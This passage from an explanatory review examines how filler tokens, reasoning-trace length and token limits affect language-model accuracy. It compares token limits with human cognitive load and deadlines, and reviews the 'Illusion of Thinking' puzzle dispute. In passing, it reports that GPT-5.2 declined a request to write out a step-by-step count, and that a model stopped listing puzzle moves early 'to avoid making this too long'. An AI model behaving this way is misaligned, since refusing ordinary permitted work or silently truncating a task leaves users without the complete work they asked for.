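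Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models. The table shows accuracy without filler and with it:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Add two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
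| Solve linked equations | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

(In the last example, ab and da are the names of variables, and the real prompts contained more equations.)

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but scrambling the numbers or letters reduced the benefit. Filler placed before the question did not help, which would be expected if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question. Large models do not always benefit from filler. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

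Kimi K2.5, a newer model trained to reason, could also write the filler itself. When Brauer and colleagues told it not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler, it complied in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, counting to 25 raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

### What models compute over the dots

Researchers can also look at the vectors over the filler in open-weight models. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to a vector from an earlier layer to show which tokens that vector would favour. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first fact appeared over the early filler dots and the second over later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were still readable but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to combine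 them.

To check that the model used this information, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored vectors at the filler positions from a source problem into another problem. On the equations, this changed the answer about 35% of the time. Most of the new answers matched neither problem, but in 6% of cases the model gave the source problem's answer. In general, the source problem's correct answer also rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible tokens.

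Brauer and colleagues then compared filler with written steps on the same equations. With written steps, each intermediate result appeared just before the model wrote it. With filler, the results appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered at once, but spread over many positions. We would expect this if filler gives a model more room without more depth. The comparison covers only one task and relies on averaged pictures, so they do not claim to have shown that the two methods differ.

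The filler dots helped with the equations even though each result depends on the last. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of them without filler, so it must already have had enough layers for many of these chains. The dots may have helped it do each calculation more reliably, or find the relevant equations among the others.

### Content against length

If filler helps, a trace might owe some of its benefit to its length alone. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested this on 25 models that wrote out their reasoning. They sampled many solutions to the same question from each model and paired a short one with another at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. The main tests used MATH-500:

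| Models | Accuracy of longer solutions minus that of shorter ones |
|---|---|
| 13 independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 points |
| 5 DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 points |
| 5 models not trained to reason | +0.4 points |

Longer solutions made little difference when the plan was the same. Extra length looked harmful if solutions were compared without matching their plans, because models write more when they struggle.

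Wang and Reid also labelled what the extra text in the longer solutions did, without knowing which solutions were correct. Checking results, unlike restating or elaborating on earlier steps, distinguished cases where the longer solution won from cases where it lost, at least for the DeepSeek models and to some extent for the other reasoning models. Judging whether two solutions follow the same plan is partly subjective, but the pattern held when a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, made the judgements.

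In another experiment, the researchers padded short solutions with fluent but irrelevant text until they were as long as detailed ones. Across six models, padding changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 percentage points. Every model did better, by 2 to 25 points, with unpadded solutions that were somewhat more detailed and similar in length to the padded ones (about 139 words, against 119). The benefit came mainly from the extra detail, not the number of tokens.

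This is consistent with the gains from filler in the no-trace condition. Wang and Reid added filler to solutions that already contained the steps, so the models had much less left to compute. Their study also tested different models, and not every model can benefit from filler.

A reasoning trace usually helps far more than filler. On Greenblatt's competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45% with no extra text, 51% with filler and 91% with up to 12,000 reasoning tokens, so filler provided about an eighth of the benefit of reasoning. Filler can provide a much larger share on other tasks. On the linked equations, filler alone raised DeepSeek V3's score by 30 points, out of a possible gain of at most 69 from any method.

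## Is a token limit like cognitive load in humans?

Psychologists have long studied how people reason under a deadline or while doing a second task. If a token limit impairs models in a similar way, their findings might predict which problems a model will fail on when its chain of thought is short.

### Working memory and second tasks

Working memory holds information for a short time while a person uses it. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) describes Alan Baddeley's influential model, which divides working memory into three parts. The phonological loop stores and rehearses speech, the visuospatial sketchpad does the same for images and locations, and the central executive directs attention and controls processing.

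Working memory is small. People can typically repeat back about seven digits, but only about five in reverse order. Halford, Wilson and Phillips proposed in 1998 that the important limit is how many variables a person can relate at once, which they put at about four for adults. To handle more, people have to group the variables or work in stages, and a written trace also lets a model work in stages.

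Psychologists use the dual-task method to find out whether a task uses working memory. People do the main task while doing a second one that loads a particular part of working memory. If the main task needs that part too, performance should drop.

In an early experiment, Baddeley and Graham Hitch asked people to judge statements about the order of two letters, such as "A is not preceded by B" for the pair AB (which is true). While doing this, they had to keep saying "the", counting from one to six, or repeating a random six-digit number. They took longer to judge the statements when what they had to say was more complex.

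Hagemann and colleagues gave 60 people a standard intelligence test while they did one of four second tasks. Loading the central executive lowered their scores, and differences in load explained 15% of the variation between people. With tests of working memory in place of the intelligence test, load explained 40%. A second task therefore takes up only part of a person's working memory, whereas the no-trace condition removes the trace completely.

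### Syllogisms and dot patterns

*Dual Processing in Reasoning* (De Neys, 2006) is the best-known use of this method to separate two kinds of reasoning. According to dual-process theory, people answer either quickly and automatically, relying on beliefs and associations, or slowly, relying on logic and using working memory. A second task should therefore disrupt only the slow process.

De Neys gave 308 first-year psychology students eight syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The students had to assume that the premises were true and decide whether the conclusion followed. In half of the syllogisms, logic and belief pointed to different answers:

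| Type | Example | Follows? | Believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk. | Yes | No |
| No conflict | All fruits can be eaten. Hamburgers can be eaten. Therefore, hamburgers are fruits. | No | No |

Before each syllogism, some students saw a pattern of dots in a three-by-three grid for 850 milliseconds, which they had to reproduce after answering. The light-load pattern was three dots in a row, and the heavy-load pattern was four dots in a more complicated arrangement. A third group had no dots to remember.

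The dots made no difference when logic and belief agreed. When they conflicted, accuracy fell as the load increased. Compared with no load, a heavy load lowered accuracy by 13% among students with large working memories, 16% among those in the middle third and 22% among those with small ones, but the differences between these groups were not statistically significant. De Neys concluded that all the students, even those with the least working memory, had tried to reason logically, because otherwise the load would have had nothing to disrupt.

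The students remembered the dots well (about 89% of them under a heavy load), so they had not ignored the second task. If the load had made the premises harder to read, it should have affected both kinds of syllogism.

The selectivity test for token limits uses the same logic, subtracting the loss on one kind of task from the loss on another. But De Neys kept the number of reasoning steps the same. Both kinds of syllogism had two premises, and they differed in whether a person could get the right answer from belief alone. The closest comparison for models is therefore between two-hop questions with and without a shortcut.

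The unchanged scores on the no-conflict syllogisms also don't show that people reasoned as well under load as without it. Someone who relied on belief instead of logic would still have said that hamburgers are not fruits. Similarly, a model could still output the birthplace of the author of *Hamlet* if a token limit prevented it from doing the two hops.

Language models have had trouble with conflicts of this kind too. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) used 150 problems designed to tempt people into a wrong answer. One asks when a colony that doubles every day, and takes 60 days to reach its full size, will be half that size. The answer is 59 days, but many people say 30. The smallest models mostly gave confused answers. Larger ones gave the tempting answer, but ChatGPT largely did not.

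### Correct answers without time to think

Early versions of dual-process theory treated logical answers as a sign of slow thinking. Bago and De Neys later challenged this with a two-response method. People first answer under a tight deadline, a load on working memory, or both, and then answer again after thinking. If logic always needs slow thinking, the first answers to conflict problems should be wrong.

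Kosourikhina and Handley (2025) explain in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* that some people gave the correct answer straight away. Many researchers concluded that people have "logical intuitions", meaning that they can respond to the logic of a simple argument without deliberating. Similarly, a model that answers a two-hop question in a single forward pass raises the possibility that a process usually thought to need explicit steps can happen without them.

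Kosourikhina and Handley doubt that these intuitions involve logic. They point to arguments like this one:

All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers.

The argument is invalid, because many things that need water are not flowers. People often accept arguments of this form, even with letters in place of familiar words. In the studies that Kosourikhina and Handley cite, about 60% to 70% accepted "if P then Q; Q; therefore P". People may be using a matching rule, accepting a conclusion when its terms match those in the premises. The same rule would lead them to accept many valid arguments, so they would often be right without using logic.

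Some of the evidence for logical intuitions disappeared when researchers controlled for surface features of this kind. In other experiments, people tended to like valid conclusions more than invalid ones, which seemed to show that they notice validity automatically. But people with a load on working memory were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, even when they only had to rate their liking, so the process was probably not fully automatic.

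The same objection applies to how researchers label their problems. The hamburger argument has the same form as the argument about roses. If people's first impression is that arguments of this form are valid, that impression conflicts with their knowledge that hamburgers are not fruits. De Neys, however, classed the problem as having no conflict.

Researchers studying models have had a similar dispute, so Yang and colleagues excluded questions with possible shortcuts from SOCRATES. The human experiments also used short arguments, usually with two premises, so quick correct answers would not show that a person could follow a five-hop chain without deliberating.

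It is therefore risky to treat a model's immediate answers as the fast process and its traces as the slow one. GPT-6 Astra answered the airport question without any reasoning tokens, but a person would almost certainly need to work through the hops one at a time. A trace can also be a fluent imitation of earlier solutions, which is closer to what the theory calls fast, associative thinking.

### Trace length and response time

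De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison, between how long people take and how many tokens models write, in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave the same problems to people and reasoning models, and timed the people to the millisecond. For the models, they counted reasoning tokens instead of time, because running time depends on the hardware.

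According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort of the seven types of problem for both people and models, and the ARC challenge took the most. In the ARC challenge, they had to work out how one coloured grid had become another and apply the same change to a new grid. Within each type, problems that took people longer also tended to produce longer traces from the models.

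The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two quantities follow each other, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect match. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between trace length and people's response times averaged 0.57 for problems of the same type and was 0.97 for the averages of the seven types. The 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only seven points, ranging from simple sums to grid puzzles, and almost any measure of effort would put these in roughly the right order. The 0.57 is a better test. At that level, trace length accounted for about a third of the variation in response times (0.57² is 0.32).

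The result led to three critical letters and three replies, which Hu and Wang (2026) summarise in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. Vankov and colleagues changed the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and found little effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found that the model wrote long traces for problems as simple as 2 + 2. They suggested that trace length might reflect a pattern learned in training rather than how much computation a problem needs. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and reflect several aspects of a problem's complexity.

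Y. Hu argued in another letter that a trace may help a model write its next tokens without showing how it reaches its answer. The reply was that trace length can still predict how much effort a problem takes people. People's own accounts of how they solved a problem are not fully reliable either.

Dujmović argued that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism. A bird and a car, for example, both take longer to cover a longer distance, but they move in very different ways. De Varda and colleagues largely accepted this. They said that the match is in how people and models distribute effort between problems, and that they do not claim both follow the same procedure.

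Hu and Wang tested whether the match between models' reasoning traces and people's response times depends on effort. They ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven types of problem. The average match was almost identical at every level, and for averages of the six types, r stayed at about 0.89. However, the effort setting barely changed the length of most traces, so the result is little evidence of what a strict token limit would do. The statistical tests also fell in the range researchers treat as inconclusive.

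Their results on arithmetic are more informative. They compared easier and harder versions of each problem, such as sums with two or three numbers and sums with or without carrying. Models wrote more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, and people also took longer over it. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a longer sum gives a model more to write about. Carrying is a better test, since 14 + 12 and 14 + 18 are the same length. When the sums were in digits, carrying made people reliably slower and lengthened the larger model's traces. When the sums were in words, carrying had no reliable effect on either. A model whose traces were always about the same length would not show this pattern.

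Hu and Wang argue that models acquire the match through reinforcement learning. Part of their evidence comes from Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, who studied distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger model's traces:

| Model | Average correlation with human response times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 0.64 |
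| DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model | 0.56 |
| Smaller models before distillation | 0.53 |
| The same smaller models after distillation | 0.34 |

The distilled models had learned to write long traces, but the length of their traces matched human response times less closely than before distillation. This is good evidence that a model can copy the form of reasoning without copying how the teacher divides its effort among problems. However, models not trained to reason at length already had correlations of 0.53 to 0.56 with human response times, so reinforcement learning can explain only a small part of the match.

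None of these experiments both limited the model's reasoning trace and gave people a matching deadline. They show that people tend to take more time, and models tend to use more tokens, on harder problems. They don't show that halving a model's tokens has the same effect as halving a person's time.

### Giving models a memory test

To find out whether a token limit overloads a model's working memory, we need to know how much working memory the model has. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave six open-weight models the tests that psychologists use on people. The models had 7 to 72 billion parameters and are now a few generations old.

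| Test | Typical human accuracy | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 0% | 99–100% |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0% | 0–83% |
| Remember numbers while checking sums | 53% | 92–99% |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 48% | 66–98% |
| Say whether a letter matches the one three turns earlier | 75% | 67–85% |

The models did far better than people at repeating digits, mostly because they didn't have to remember them. A person hears each digit once, while a model still has all 50 in its prompt when it answers and can use attention to copy them in order. A person reading the digits from a sheet of paper would also do very well.

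Reversing the digits was harder for the models even though the digits were still in the prompt, so their difficulty was in manipulating the information, not storing it. All of the models also scored well below the usual human range of 70% to 80% on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which the player has to work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Two small reasoning models did better on a test of ignoring distractions but not on the card task.

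These results weaken the analogy with cognitive load. Remembering dots in a grid makes reasoning harder for people because the dots compete with the premises for limited working memory. Under a token limit, the model can still read the whole question, but it loses the space where it would write intermediate results, such as Tesla's age at death, for use in the next step.

### Dual tasks for models

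Researchers have also tried to impose cognitive load on models directly. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) alternated the words of a sentence with the numbers and symbols of a simple sum, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". They then asked a question about the sentence, such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?"

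Some of the sentences were plausible ("The bartender blended the cocktail") and some were not ("The cocktail blended the bartender"). Earlier research suggests that people under load pay less attention to grammar and more to what would make sense, so they may read the second sentence as if it were the first. If so, load should widen the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences.

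Each model read the sentences in three conditions: without sums, with sums it could ignore, and with sums it had to solve before answering. Emura and Sugawara also tested a small group of people, with these results:

| Condition | Plausible | Implausible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sums | 95% | 92% | 2.5 points |
| Sums to ignore | 88% | 84% | 3.5 points |
| Sums to solve | 82% | 75% | 6.4 points |

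The gap grew as expected, but only 14 of the 33 participants met the conditions for inclusion, too few for a statistical test. The gaps were calculated from unrounded figures.

Three of the seven models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, showed a similar change when they had to solve the sums, though the effect was small for o3-mini and o4-mini, which stayed close to 100% accurate throughout. The other four models did worse as soon as the sums appeared in the sentence, and having to solve them generally didn't lower accuracy further. Their difficulty seems to have come from the messy text rather than the second task.

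Even for the first three, it is unclear whether the second task loaded anything like working memory. A person has to keep the sentence in mind while adding, but a model can solve all the sums, write down the answers and then return to the sentence, which is still in the prompt. The experiment also set no token limit, so it tests the effect of extra work and distraction, not of a shorter trace. The ten-task prompts described earlier come closer to combining extra work with a shorter trace, because the models wrote less about each task when they had more tasks.

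*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of puzzles based on cognitive load theory, which John Sweller developed to explain why some problems are hard to learn from. The theory distinguishes between the load from a problem's own complexity, the load from irrelevant material, and the effort of building an understanding of the problem. The puzzles vary the first through the number of people and attributes, the second through the share of irrelevant statements, and the third through the total number of statements.

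In one puzzle, Brent starts with green socks and purple gloves, and last listened to classical music. In the first statement, the people wearing green socks listen to electronic music. In the second, the people who last listened to classical music and are wearing purple gloves put on yellow gloves. Brent keeps his purple gloves because he has just listened to electronic music. The puzzles have between 20 and 250 such statements and end with a question about one person.

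Of the three factors, length lowered accuracy the most in the 22 reasoning models that Kaiser and colleagues tested. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 100% with 20 statements to 76% with 250. With 250 statements, OpenAI's o3 scored 68% and every other model scored 50% or less. Accuracy also fell as the puzzles became more complex.

Most models did worst when about a quarter to a half of the statements affected the person in question and the rest were irrelevant. One possible reason is that, in a puzzle of fixed length, replacing irrelevant statements with relevant ones removes distractors but adds changes to keep track of.

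Kaiser and colleagues treat length as a stand-in for the effort of understanding a problem, but length also reflects how many steps must be composed. Whether a statement applies to Brent depends on how the earlier ones changed his situation, so a puzzle with 250 statements can require up to 250 checks in sequence. If each check can go wrong, we would expect the drop in accuracy on long puzzles even if nothing is overloaded.

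Kaiser and colleagues limited the puzzle and response together to about 32,000 tokens, which was too few for some attempts at the longest puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of tokens on 268 of the 350 puzzles with 250 statements, so it could get at most 23% of them right. GPT-5 ran out on 32, more than a third of its failures at this length. The limit therefore caused some of the apparent effect of load, particularly for models that wrote long traces. Kaiser and colleagues caution that "load" in a model means limits on computation, not a small biological memory.

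### Memory demands and token demands

Even when a model has no fixed token limit, the methods that use the most tokens may not be the ones that place the heaviest cognitive load on a person. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) asked models to work out which two variables in a list determined an outcome. The task is like working out which two switches in a row control a light, given a record of when the light was on.

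One method is to check one pair of switches against the whole record before moving on to the next. This puts little load on working memory, because there is only one pair to remember. The other method is to start with every possible pair and cross off those that each line of the record rules out. With 16 switches there are 120 pairs, far too many for a person to hold in mind. But if the light comes on only when both of its switches are on, a single line can rule out dozens of pairs.

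DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3 mostly checked pairs one at a time when there were few switches, and crossed pairs off more often when there were many. They crossed pairs off less often when each line of the record ruled out fewer pairs. Hu, Roshan and Varma compare this with the way people weigh the benefits of a method against the mental effort it takes. But a model can write the remaining pairs in its trace, so a long list uses tokens rather than memory. The method that would overwhelm a person's working memory may be the shorter one for a model to write out.

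When an ordinary Qwen3 model had to give only the final answer, its accuracy soon dropped to chance or below. It could not write out either method, regardless of how much memory each would have required of a person.

### What a token limit takes away

The handicaps that psychologists use usually affect one of a trace's two roles, as a record and as extra computation, much more than the other:

| Handicap | Record of intermediate results | Further steps in sequence |
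|---|---|---|
| Person with a second task | Less room in working memory | Still possible, often more slowly |
| Person with a deadline | Working memory left free | Cut short |
| Person repeating a word aloud | Inner speech blocked, other memory left free | Still possible |
| Person without pencil and paper | Written record gone, working memory left free | Still possible |
| Model in the no-trace condition | Written record gone | Limited by the layers of the network |

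People given a second task can make up for some of the lost memory by taking longer, as they did when Baddeley and Hitch asked them to repeat numbers. A model that has to answer immediately cannot do this. Researchers can still borrow the design of cognitive load experiments, in which a handicap should lower performance on one kind of problem but not another. However, they can't use the size of the losses in people to predict a model's losses, and a drop in accuracy under a token limit isn't evidence that the model's memory was full.

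A token limit is more like a deadline than like cognitive load, because a deadline also limits how many steps someone can take. The MIT News article makes this comparison, noting that a person who had to solve a hard problem instantly would probably fail too. This comparison supports the prediction that accuracy should fall most on problems with many steps that must happen in order.

It matters whether a model is told the limit in advance. A model asked for a 50-word trace is like a student who knows how long the exam will last, while a model whose trace is cut off is like a student who has to hand in the paper without warning. This fits the larger losses that Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues found when the limit was imposed from outside.

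Comparing people who naturally answer quickly or slowly is a poor substitute for setting a deadline. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), people had to choose which two cards to turn over to test a rule. Those who answered more slowly did better than chance when the rule was about a realistic situation, but not when it was arbitrary. The extra time may have helped them, or they may have been more careful or more able to begin with. Comparing long and short traces that a model wrote without a token limit has the same weakness.

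Blocking a person's inner speech is like limiting a model's tokens in that both restrict the use of words. A person who has to keep saying "the" cannot easily talk through a problem, but can still think about it. De Varda and his colleagues argue that people do not think in language, and that the models' real computation probably isn't in language either, since traces can contain errors or nonsense and still lead to the right answer. If so, a token limit would have little effect on the form of a model's reasoning, but it would still reduce the amount of computation. A model that solves a problem without a trace can do without the words on that problem, but one that fails may have needed either the words or the forward passes used to generate them.

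Removing a model's written record is most like taking away a person's pencil and paper. Someone multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper can write down each partial product and forget it until the final addition. Without paper, they have to hold the partial products in working memory, and most people would soon lose track. But they could still spend ten minutes on the problem and rework any part they had forgotten, whereas a standard model without a trace has only one pass through its layers.

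A looped model is more like a person working without paper, because it can repeat its layers without writing anything down. Filler tokens are a poorer match because they let a model do more calculations in parallel, which people can rarely do. When an ordinary model fails a problem without a written trace, the missing record and the missing computation are equally good explanations. If a looped model with enough repetitions still failed a problem that it could solve with a trace, the cause would more likely be the missing record.

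## What else a token limit changes, and how to design a cleaner test

A token limit can lower a model's accuracy for reasons that have little to do with how many steps the model can compute. For example, the limit may leave no room for the answer, or the model may ignore the limit. Researchers can check for most of these problems, but few experiments check for all of them. A well-known dispute about puzzles illustrates these problems.

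### Did the limit change the trace?

Tomlinson and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to count the 1s in a list one bit at a time. Some responses did this, some gave only a total, and one opened with "I can't provide the requested step-by-step chain-of-thought counting" and then gave the right answer. They suspect that OpenAI trains or instructs its models not to reveal their hidden reasoning. Average accuracy over all these responses is a poor measure of how well the model counts in writing, because some of them contain no written count.

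Researchers can measure the length of every trace, read a sample, and report how often the model complied. They should give results for all responses as well as for the compliant ones. Dropping noncompliant responses can bias the comparison, because a model may comply more often on questions that are easy for it.

An effort setting needs a similar check, because it may only set a maximum length that most traces never reach. In Hu and Wang's experiment, arithmetic traces were about equally long at high and low effort. When trace length barely changes, unchanged accuracy is not evidence that a model can solve the problems as accurately with fewer tokens.

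Hidden reasoning is harder to detect. Tomlinson and colleagues left out Claude models partly because they could not get the number of reasoning tokens, and Greenblatt could not fully rule out hidden reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro. Including at least one open-weight model is safest, because researchers can see every token it writes.

### Cut off, asked to be brief, or made to answer at once

In the experiments with several tasks in one prompt, models lost more accuracy when the limit was imposed externally than when they limited their own token use. An experiment can measure this extra loss by applying the same limit with and without a warning in the prompt. In both cases, the software should force an answer at the limit so that an unfinished trace doesn't automatically count as wrong.

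Answering immediately may also be unfamiliar to a model trained to reason first. When Nadgir and colleagues made Qwen3-32B answer arithmetic problems immediately, its predictions of the answer were about as uncertain as its predictions of the next word in ordinary Wikipedia text. Perhaps the model could not compute the answer in one pass, but the uncertainty may also have been about how to respond to such a request.

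Researchers can separate these explanations by asking one-hop questions in the same format. If a model answers them immediately and correctly, the format is not the problem. Researchers can also make the format more familiar by putting several examples of immediate answers in the prompt. Fine-tuning an open-weight model to answer immediately would make it even more familiar, but might also teach the model to compose.

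### Shortcuts that skip the steps

Researchers have tried to rule out shortcuts like the one from *Hamlet* to Stratford by searching public text or teaching models invented facts. Another option is to build problems from random parts that cannot have appeared in training.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) does this with hidden rules that turn a row of bits into a single bit. Each rule is a sum of random terms, in which two 1s add to 0. The model gets the terms found so far and a new batch of examples, and must find the next term. The known terms don't help it predict the next one, because all the terms are random. The examples alone help little, because the known terms scramble their outputs. The model has to work out what the known terms contribute to each example's output, remove it, and look for a pattern in what is left.

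Both small and frontier models found the next term less often as the number of known terms grew, and the small models failed sooner. Accuracy did not collapse this way when the models could write and run code. Koplow and colleagues supplied the correct earlier terms each time, so mistakes could not carry over between steps. But their measure of depth is not quite a count of sequential steps, because a model can work out each known term's contribution separately and then add them up. A deeper problem therefore mainly requires more calculation for each example.

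### Tokens are not steps

Models use very different numbers of tokens for the same work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models on CogniLoad, the puzzles about people's clothes and music described earlier. It counted one unit of work for each condition the solver must check and each change it must apply. The models averaged between 13.7 and 127 tokens per unit. At those rates, a limit of 1,000 tokens would cover about 73 units for the briefest model and 8 for the wordiest.

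One remedy is to set the limit as a share of each model's usual trace length on the same type of question. Another is to limit the number of intermediate results the model may write, but steps are hard to count because, as Koplow and colleagues point out, their number depends on how finely one divides the problem. Multiplying 7 by 49 takes one step for someone who remembers the product and several for someone who doesn't.

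### Long traces and hard questions

Models write more when they struggle, so wrong answers often follow long traces. Among the responses that finished in the study by Kaiser and colleagues, incorrect ones were on average 1.23 times as long as correct ones. This difference alone doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors.

Trace length isn't a reliable measure of difficulty. In Nadgir and colleagues' theory, the maximum benefit of a trace depends on the number of possible answers and the variety of the inputs, not on the trace's length. To measure the effect of length, researchers have to set the token limits themselves, test each question under several limits, and compare the results question by question.

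### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), has several of these problems. It reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle passes a certain size. The researchers chose puzzles because they distrusted mathematics benchmarks. Models had done worse on the 2025 AIME contest than on the 2024 one, although people had done better, so the models may have seen some of the 2024 problems in training. Puzzles also let the researchers add steps without changing the rules.

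| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
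| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base model. The models had up to 64,000 tokens and 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. Models without reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones.

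The traces grew with puzzle size at first, but became shorter near the point of failure, usually when the model still had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help, even though they then only had to carry it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

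### What the replies explained

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the experiments were at fault. The first objection was that the answers to large Tower of Hanoi puzzles did not fit in the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, the final list of moves alone has these lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens in the answer |
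|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could have listed the moves for 13 disks or more. But most models failed with fewer than nine disks, where the answer would have taken only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that the models stopped early to keep their answers short. In a replication by someone else, one model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

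The second objection is decisive, though limited in scope. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, and Shojaee and colleagues used such a boat for the larger puzzles, so the models scored zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the program accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so the models may have been doing extra work that didn't improve their scores.

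Shojaee and colleagues responded by dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also found that the first wrong move came at about move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and usually within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list, so these errors are good evidence that the token limit did not cause the failures on medium-sized puzzles. Their NeurIPS 2025 paper still reports a complete collapse.

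Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though the test was too small for firm statistics. The result shows that the models knew the method, a standard programming exercise, but not that they could carry it out themselves. Carrying it out is the ability in question here, because each move depends on where earlier moves left the disks.

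### Later tests of the puzzles

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output-limit explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so shorter answers were not enough to fix the problem. But the test introduced a confound, because a model that starts in the middle of a puzzle has to work out which part of the solution it has reached, which isn't necessary when it writes all the moves in one continuous list.

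On River Crossing, they tested only solvable puzzles, and the results were very different. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which can take about 200 moves. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, like the one in the three-pair puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a three-person boat. Few sequences of moves solve these, so the model has to search, whereas with a larger boat it can repeat a simple pattern. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, though many experiments use it to measure composition.

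Newer models also do well on block stacking. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved these problems even when they were disguised, and that the number of reasoning tokens it used grew in proportion to the length of the task.

The suddenness of the collapse is weaker evidence than it looks. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles, with GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro among them. Accuracy often fell by more than half beyond a certain size. They argue that a model that really followed a method would get worse gradually, while a sudden fall is a sign of pattern matching. But suppose that a model gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake:

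| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Nothing about this imaginary model changes between six disks and twelve. The fall is steep because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that real errors do not follow this simple formula well. They propose that small errors in attention build up over a long task until one of them changes a token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it becomes

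accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

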